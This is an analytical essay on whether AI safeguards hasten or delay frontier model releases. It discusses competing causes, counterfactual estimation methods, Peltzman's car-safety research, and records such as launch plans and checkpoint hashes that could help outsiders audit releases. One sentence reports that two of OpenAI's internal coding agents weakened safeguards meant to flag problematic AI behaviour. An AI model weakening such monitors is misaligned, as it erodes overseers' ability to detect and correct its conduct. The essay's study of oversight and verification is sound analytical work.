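1. Progress depends on both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times.
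3. New ideas also get harder to find, so by now the figure may be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

On these assumptions, if researchers work ten times as fast, progress is only twice as fast. The company can then release better models at the same intervals or similar models more often.

The timing is also a problem for this explanation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. Its research agents' total running time was less than the hours its people worked until June, but had reached 3.1 times those hours by mid-August. The average gap between OpenAI's flagship releases had already halved between 2024 and 2025, and its numbered launches became less frequent in the months when agents were doing the most work.

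METR's findings support this. METR attributes most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI but, as Lorica reports, thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. AI help is therefore a good explanation for faster progress in 2026 but a poor one for the earlier jump in releases. It could matter more for future releases, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

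If AI help is speeding up releases, developers with better coding models should release faster, regardless of how good their safeguards are. A developer with excellent coding models and poor safeguards would be the best test. Anthropic and OpenAI are strong in both, so the pattern Mollick noticed fits either explanation.

### Cheaper progress

Developers pretrain a base model on a huge amount of text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as solving science problems and writing code. They can repeat this second stage on the same base model and release each result. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*, OpenAI's GPT-4o was the basis for o1, o3 and o4-mini, so at least four products came from one base model.

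Training has also become more efficient. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of the same capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a training run that used a year's computing budget would need two months of the same budget a year later.

A developer can use the savings to train more models, train one much stronger model, or do research. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies use a lot of computing power on experiments to find the best training methods before committing to a long and costly pretraining run.

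The timing fits well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the top capability score began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and developers began to focus more on reinforcement learning. Over the following year, Anthropic and OpenAI each took less time between flagship releases.

This explanation predicts many small steps at any developer that adopts the method, however good its safeguards are. Across the field, the gains from one leading model to the next have become smaller, as predicted, but Anthropic's have grown. Claude Mythos doesn't look like a small step. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it costs about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times larger. The possible reasons he gives for Anthropic's jump in 2026 include an unusually large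 increase in computing power and the company catching up after lagging behind.

Pretraining loss, a measure of how well a base model predicts text, could help test the explanation. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Releases built on the same base model should therefore share the same loss. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves in late 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model shows a large improvement in both loss and overall capability, so big pretraining advances are still happening.

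Cheaper progress explains frequent releases better than it explains short tests. A small update to a model that evaluators have already examined may need only a few days of testing. But METR had just six days with o1-preview, which was OpenAI's first reasoning model rather than a small update.

### Revenue, investors and customers

A new model can attract customers and reassure investors, which gives a developer a reason to launch whether or not its safeguards have improved. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before the company sold shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. He also notes that the company has committed roughly $800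 billion to computing power. Anthropic needs growing revenue to meet those commitments, and better models are its main way of getting it.

Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next pretraining run without waiting for its competitors, so it evidently had some freedom to slow down despite commercial pressure.

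Investors have reasons to want both speed and caution. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge* advised them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. But *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders could lose far more from a careless launch than from a late one, and Anthropic's share price rose on the day it announced the delay.

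If investors drive release dates, launches should cluster before fundraising and stock market listings. Anthropic had some reason to hurry. When it first filed to go public in June, analysts thought listing before OpenAI could be decisive, because investors might not have the appetite for two such large offerings at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 about a week after that filing, and Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. But this timing is weak evidence of investor influence, because Anthropic releases a flagship every 29 days or so, which puts most dates in the year within ten days of a launch.

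The public evidence doesn't show how much revenue a company would lose by launching a week later. There is better evidence that safeguards affected Fable 5's release date, since Anthropic moved staff to safeguard work and a manager credited the safeguards with the timing.

### How the causes mix with safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI have strong safeguards and frequent releases, but they also have good coding models and a lot of computing power. If developers with large computing budgets made six releases a year, those with small budgets made two, and only the first group could afford strong safeguards, then safeguards and release frequency would correlate perfectly even if safeguards had no effect on the schedule. Comparing developers with similar budgets would help, but there are very few of them. Overall wealth can't be the whole explanation, because Google and Meta make much larger profits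 than Anthropic or OpenAI but release flagship models less often.

AI agents that speed up research are one rival cause that also affects safeguards directly. They can help write classifiers and safety tests, which could get a model through a release gate sooner. EconoTimes reports that the amount of work OpenAI's researchers put into safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, though OpenAI attributes this to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Agents can also make safeguards worse. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

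A safeguard that slows work on one model can speed up work on others. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted research on GPT-6 Astra to more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall. Astra-class models had therefore used about a quarter of the combined allocation, which fell by only about 2%.

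If OpenAI had then released a smaller model early, an outsider might have credited better safeguards, when the real cause would have been a restriction that freed up chips for other work. The data cover a short period and measure training and experiments, so they don't show that any launch date changed. But they show that a developer can easily shift its effort when a safety rule covers only one model.

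Competition can also determine whether a developer uses a safety gain to test more or to release sooner. Suppose a company finishes its classifiers four weeks before a planned launch. With no close rival, it might give outside testers the extra four weeks. With a rival about to launch, it might release the model immediately. The early launch then depends on both the classifiers and the rival. If either were missing, the model would come out on the original date, so the speed-up can't sensibly be divided between safeguards and competition. Amodei uses the same logic to argue for coordination. If developers slow down together, he argues, they can use the time for safety without losing their commercial advantage.

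The table shows what each cause would be expected to produce if it acted alone.

| Cause | Release cadence | Testing windows | Publication lag | Differences between developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-funded acceleration | Speeds up after safeguards improve | Shorter where developers trust existing safeguards | Little change, or shorter if cards reuse earlier work | Biggest speed-up where release gates are strict and safeguards have just improved |
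| Competition | Speeds up when a rival is close to launching | Shorter when a rival is close to launching | Longer, if developers launch before finishing the report | Those with weak safeguards speed up as much as those with strong ones |
| AI-assisted research | Speeds up as coding models improve | Shorter for tests that AI can run or design | Shorter, if AI helps write the cards | Speed-up follows coding ability |
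| Cheaper progress | Many small releases from each base model | Shorter for updates, unchanged for new base models | Short, with more addenda and fewer full cards | Speed-up wherever developers keep retraining the same base model |
| Revenue, investors and customers | Launches bunch before fundraising, listings and major sales | Shorter before those dates | No clear effect | Biggest speed-up at companies that depend most on selling models |

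## How could anyone know the release schedule without safeguards?

Nobody can know for certain what the release schedule would have been without safeguards, because each model is released only once. Researchers can estimate it, but there are so few frontier developers and releases that the results depend mostly on the researchers' assumptions. Better records from inside the companies would help more than better statistical methods.

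Let T(1) be a model's release date with its safeguards, and T(0) the date it would have had without them. The effect of the safeguards is T(0) − T(1), in days, and a negative number means they delayed the release. For example, if a model launches on June 9 and would have launched on September 1 without safeguards, they brought the release forward by 84 days. Outsiders see only the June date. Collecting more launches doesn't solve the problem, because each one adds an unknown date as well as a known one.

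Some models never launch. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so that model has no T(1). A developer that couldn't make a model safe enough might also abandon it and wait for the next one, so that model would have no T(0). A list of public launches leaves out abandoned models, and safety may have mattered most for those.

### With a release gate or without one?

"Without safeguards" can mean two very different things, depending on whether the developer would still have had a release gate. Suppose a developer with a gate finishes its safeguards on date S and has everything else ready, such as the model and the chips to run it, on date R. It launches on the later of the two:

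T(1) = max(R, S)

Without the new safeguards, a developer that keeps its gate can't launch before S′, the later date when it would have had good enough safeguards by some other route, so T(0) = max(R, S′). If it has no gate, it launches as soon as everything else is ready, so T(0) = R.

The table uses invented dates. The safeguards are ready on June 9, and without the new work they would have been ready on September 1.

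| Everything else ready | Actual launch | Effect if the gate stays | Effect if there is no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1 | June 9 | 84 days earlier | 39 days later |
| August 15 | August 15 | 17 days earlier | None |
| September 15 | September 15 | None | None |

In the top row, the same safeguards either sped up the launch by 12 weeks or delayed it by more than five weeks, depending on the comparison. In the bottom row, they made no difference because something else determined the launch date.

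Anthropic's Mythos-class models are a real example of the top row. Anthropic's staff reportedly began using Mythos on February 24, 2026, and the company released Claude Fable 5 to everyone on June 9, when it judged its safeguards robust enough. If Anthropic would have kept its gate without those safeguards, they brought general release forward from some unknown date after June 9. If it would have had no gate, it could have launched as early as February 24, and waiting for the safeguards delayed release by up to 105 days.

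It is also uncertain when Fable 5 would have launched without safeguards. Anthropic priced it at less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and gave subscribers access in stages because it expected very high demand and had limited capacity. It may have needed part of the spring to make the model cheaper to run or to find enough chips. If that work would have taken until April 30 anyway, the safeguards delayed the launch by only 40 days. This comparison also treats two models as one release, although Fable 5 is a later model than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never released to the public.

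Offsetting applies when a developer keeps its release gate, but a developer may keep a strict gate only because it expects to pass it. Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote their rules in 2026, and without good safeguards either company might have relaxed them further instead of delaying a release.

A researcher could try to average over these possibilities. In the top row of the table, a 70% chance of keeping the gate and a 30% chance of dropping it would give an average effect of about 47 days earlier (0.7 × 84 − 0.3 × 39). But nobody knows the right percentages, and the actual effect would be either 84 days earlier or 39 days later.

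### Estimating the missing dates

The simplest method is to project the trend in a developer's releases from before it adopted a safeguard, then compare the projection with what happened. This works only if the trend would have continued without the safeguard. That is unlikely here, because reasoning models and cheaper training were changing release schedules around the time developers were adding stronger safeguards.

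A simple before-and-after comparison can be misleading, as it is for road deaths. Deaths per registered vehicle in the United States fell by 46% between 1979 and 2002, which looks like a success for American safety policy, but the rate fell by between 64% and 72% in three other countries, according to the website Science Serving Society.

**Difference-in-differences** builds in that kind of comparison. The researcher measures how much a developer's gaps between releases changed after it adopted a safeguard, then subtracts the change at developers that didn't adopt it. With invented numbers, suppose the adopter's average gap falls from 120 days to 70, while the others' falls from 130 to 100:

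(70 − 120) − (100 − 130) = −50 + 30 = −20 days

The others' gap shrank by 30 days without the safeguard, so the method assumes that the adopter's would have too. It attributes the remaining 20 days of the adopter's decrease to the safeguard, which gives an estimate of −20 days. (A negative number means faster releases, because it measures the change in the gap.) If each gap is 20 days shorter, the fifth launch after adoption would come 100 days earlier than it would have without the safeguard.

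The estimate is fragile because it depends on few releases. Suppose the adopter's 120 days is the average of three gaps over 360 days, and its 70 days the average of five gaps over 350 days. The table shows what happens when a researcher changes the status of one release in the middle of either period.

| Change to the count | Adopter's gap before | Adopter's gap after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
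| No change | 120 days | 70 days | 20 days shorter |
| One later release becomes a "minor update" | 120 days | 87.5 days | 2.5 days shorter |
| One more later release counts | 120 days | 58.3 days | 31.7 days shorter |
| One more earlier release counts | 90 days | 70 days | 10 days longer |

One decision about what counts as a release can eliminate or reverse the effect. Real release lists require several of these decisions, such as whether to include Google's previews or OpenAI's coding models.

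Even with a perfect count, the method works only if the adopter and the others would have changed by the same amount without the safeguard. This is the assumption most likely to fail. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI might have pulled ahead anyway because of their coding models and computing power. If those advantages alone would have cut the adopter's gap by 50 days, the true effect of the safeguard is zero.

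Another problem is that competition may lead the other developers to react to the adopter. Their gap shrank by 30 days, but if 10 of those days were a response to the adopter's faster launches, it would have shrunk by only 20 days without the safeguard. The true effect would then be 30 days, and the method would understate it by 10 days.

**A threshold comparison** uses models that are almost equally capable but fall on different sides of a rule's cutoff. Suppose a policy requires special classifiers for models that score 50 or more on a biology test. Models scoring 49 and 51 are nearly the same, so any consistent difference in how long they take to reach the public probably comes from the rule.

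This works only if developers can't influence which side of the threshold a model lands on, and if they apply the safeguards only above it. But developers run and interpret most of the tests themselves. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections without establishing that the model needed them. METR also notes that developers' policies prescribe safeguards when models approach a threshold, so a model just below it may have them too.

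A model that crosses the line becomes subject to the gate and gets the safeguards at the same time. The comparison would therefore measure how much time it takes to meet the rule, but not how much time a better classifier saves a developer that already has to meet it.

California's law sets a sharper threshold, based on the computing power used in training, and *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that New York's RAISE Act will impose the same requirements at the start of 2027. But a developer can take the threshold into account when deciding how much computing power to use. California's law also mainly requires reports at launch, so comparing models on either side of its threshold would show more about the effect of reporting requirements than about the effect of classifiers.

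**A synthetic control** is a weighted mix of other developers that matches the adopter before it introduced the safeguard. For instance, if the adopter's average gap between releases was 95 days, a researcher could give equal weight to developers with gaps of 60 and 130 days. The researcher then uses the mix's later gaps to estimate what the adopter's would have been without the safeguard.

The method fails when no mix of other developers resembles the adopter. For example, averaging developers with gaps of 60 and 130 days can't produce a gap of 40. Anthropic's closest match is OpenAI, but OpenAI launched GPT-5 with its own high-risk safeguards 11 weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4. OpenAI therefore can't represent a company without safeguards, and the developers that could are much less like Anthropic.

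### Lessons from Peltzman's study of car safety

Sam Peltzman faced the same problem when he studied the car safety rules that the United States introduced in 1966. He could count the road deaths after the rules took effect, but not how many there would have been without them. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls asking his research assistant to estimate that number so that they could compare it with the actual one.

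Peltzman used data from the years before the rules to work out how deaths had varied with economic and other conditions, then used that relationship to forecast deaths in later years. Actual deaths were about as high as the forecast. Engineering studies had implied that deaths would be 20% higher without the new equipment, according to the abstract quoted in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*. Peltzman concluded that changes in driving had offset virtually all of the expected reduction in deaths.

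The size of the offset depends almost entirely on the forecast of deaths without the rules. Suppose 50,000 people died in a year with the rules. If the forecast is also 50,000, the rules saved nobody and the offset is 100%. If that forecast is 10% too low and 55,000 people would have died, the rules saved 5,000. The engineers would have expected them to save about 9,200 (a sixth of 55,000), so the offset falls to about 45%. If 60,000 would have died, the rules saved 10,000, as the engineers would have expected, and the offset is zero.

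Peltzman's critics focused on this weakness. Joksch rebuilt the equations behind the forecast and found them too unstable to predict anything (Joksch and Peltzman, *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, 1976, which includes Peltzman's reply). In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Robertson used data Peltzman had left out to argue that the standards reduced deaths.

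Later researchers got very different answers by changing the model or the data:

- Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, found that reasonable changes to Peltzman's model altered its results considerably. Their own analysis suggested that the standards saved tens of thousands of lives in the 1970s.
- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but much less than the gain from the equipment.
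- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offsetting.

Peltzman now calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate to redo it. He still thinks it asked a good question, and he points out that his critics accept that people respond to safety rules but disagree with him about how much. He was already more cautious in a short book on the same research, Peltzman (1975), *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, which describes the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking by drivers.

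His work on medicines is in some ways closer to the AI case, because it was about how many new products reached the market. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) describes how his figures supported the idea of a "drug lag", in which regulation delays new drugs. By his count, American companies introduced about 42 drugs a year with new active ingredients from 1951 to 1962, and only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, after Congress tightened the approval rules. There was no decline before the change, so the rules are a plausible cause.

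The number of other new drugs, such as new combinations of existing ingredients, fell from 298 a year to 94, but it was already falling before the new rules, from 352 a year in 1955–1958 to 239 in 1959–1962. A forecast that continued this earlier decline would leave much less of the later drop to attribute to the rules.

The same thing happens with AI releases. Suppose a researcher treats 2026 as the first full year with the stronger safeguards that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. By Segreto's count, Anthropic's average gap between flagship releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. The researcher has to guess what the 2026 gap would have been without those safeguards.

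| Forecast for 2026 without the safeguards | Forecast gap | Apparent effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Same gap as in 2025 | 55 days | 26 days shorter |
| Same percentage fall as the year before | 26 days | 3 days longer |
| Same fall in days as the year before | −6 days | 35 days longer |

The last forecast, which extends a straight line through the first two points, is impossible because a company can't leave less than zero days between releases. The other two forecasts are both reasonable, but they lead to different conclusions about whether the safeguards sped up Anthropic's releases.

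Car researchers had far more data than the 67 flagship releases on Segreto's list. The US government collects detailed information on every fatal crash, and crashes killed 36,650 people in 2018 alone, according to LibreTexts.

Researchers still disagree about cars, though, despite having more data. Kahane (2015), at the US road safety agency, estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. But Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that research based on crash reports can't establish what causes accidents, because it leaves out drivers who didn't crash. Drivers with airbags may also drive more aggressively, so even comparing crashes in cars with and without airbags can mislead. A list of AI launches similarly omits the models that developers held back or dropped.

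### Which records would help?

A developer knows roughly when its safeguards were ready and when everything else was. If it shared both dates, outsiders could tell without any statistics which one determined the launch date. They would still have to guess when the developer would have had good enough safeguards by another route, but that is one unknown instead of three.

| Record | Does it exist? | Who can see it? |
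|---|---|---|
| Internal launch plans | Almost certainly, at every large developer | Staff, and outside assessors if the developer agrees |
| Reasons for each change of date | Probably scattered through messages and meeting notes | Mostly staff |
| Dates on which testers got access | Yes, for some models | The public, where a tester or developer publishes them |
| Reports to regulators | Yes, in the European Union | The EU's AI Office |
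| US government assessments of cyber abilities | An executive order sets up a classified process | Government agencies |
| Documents from lawsuits | Only if a case gets far enough | The parties, and the public if the court allows it |
| Fingerprints of models, filed with an auditor | Only as a proposal | The auditor |

**Launch plans.** A large company has to plan a launch in advance to reserve chips and prepare customers. Outsiders have seen only fragments of these plans, such as the October target for GPT-6.1 Astra. An ordinary plan already includes the safeguards, so it is more useful for checking T(1) than for estimating T(0).

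A plan with a fallback date would be much more useful. For example, before testing its classifiers, a developer could write down that it will launch on June 9 if they work and expects to need until September 1 if they don't. If they work and it launches on June 9, the plan gives a direct estimate that they allowed the release 84 days earlier. The developer might not have kept to the fallback date, but it would have made the estimate before knowing whether the classifiers worked.

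A developer could log its reason each time it changes a release date. It might record that it delayed a launch by a week because a classifier was blocking too many harmless requests, or because chips arrived late. An entry written that day is better evidence than an interview given months later, when the company may want credit for its caution. No large AI developer has published such a log, but the assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to ask for one.

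Developers could also behave differently when they are watched. Maheshri and Winston describe this problem in studies that put cameras in people's cars. Drivers may behave differently when they know someone is recording them, and the people who volunteer are unlikely to be the most dangerous drivers. Developers that open their launch records to outsiders may likewise be more careful than the rest.

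Published testing dates give some idea of when a model was nearly ready. miclchen records that METR got access to OpenAI's o1-mini on August 28, 2024, and to o1-preview on September 3, before both launched on September 12. OpenAI must therefore have had a testable version of o1-preview at least nine days before launch. But for many models, nobody has published such dates.

**Courts and regulators.** A court can force a company to hand over launch plans, staff messages and other documents it would not volunteer. These could be excellent evidence about one disputed release but a poor guide to ordinary ones, because people mostly sue when something has gone wrong.

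Regulators see more about releases than the public does, but most of what companies report to the EU's AI Office, for example, can stay confidential. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified framework for assessing models' cyber abilities and lets the government choose "trusted partners" for early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that both processes take place inside government agencies. Officials could learn when a model was ready for testing long before the public did.

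OpenAI has proposed a more formal system of government testing before release. Under the proposal, the government would have a deadline for testing and no power to block a launch (Khan, 2026, *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A developer could therefore ignore a bad result, but each test would still have official start and end dates. If the government published those dates afterwards, researchers could compare them across developers.

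### Dated fingerprints of models

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) suggests that developers file a hash of each new checkpoint with an auditor, which would record when a model existed even if the developer used it only internally. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and even a slight change to the file produces a different one. The auditor could later confirm which version the developer had on the filing date without receiving the model itself.

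The developer would then have to wait a fixed number of days before using the checkpoint for anything except safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to as many as 90. This is a version of a proposal in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

Under annawang's proposal, the developer could keep training the model during the wait. Also blocking further training would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. The wait would apply only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete it. An auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for instance if a developer needed a corrected model to stop one that was already causing damage.

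Outsiders currently have to rely on what companies or their staff disclose about internal use. The filing dates would let them measure the time from a checkpoint to its first internal use and then to its public release. Outsiders could also see whether a developer was shortening the internal stage while its public launches stayed on schedule.

A legal waiting period could also help with the statistics. If legislators raised the wait from 10 to 30 days, every covered developer would face the same change at once, for a reason unrelated to how good its own safeguards were. Researchers could then estimate how much an internal delay at one stage postpones public launches, although this wouldn't measure the effect of safeguards themselves.

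The record would still depend on which checkpoint the developer files. Companies can update internal models continuously, without the version numbers and launch dates that public products have. annawang therefore leaves open whether to count from the first checkpoint, the final one, or an earlier one similar enough to what the developer ends up using. A developer free to choose could make the same model look weeks older or newer.

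An auditor also needs to know that the model in use is the one on file. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders currently can't confirm that the system they are using is the one the developer tested. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a possible solution, in which a company would commit to a particular model, then attach to each answer a cryptographic proof that this model produced it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check whether companies comply with rules on the pace of AI development.

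Together, a filed hash and a proof of this kind could show that a model existed by February 24 and that the same model was answering the public's questions on June 9. To learn why the company had waited, an outsider would still need the launch plans and the reasons for changing them.
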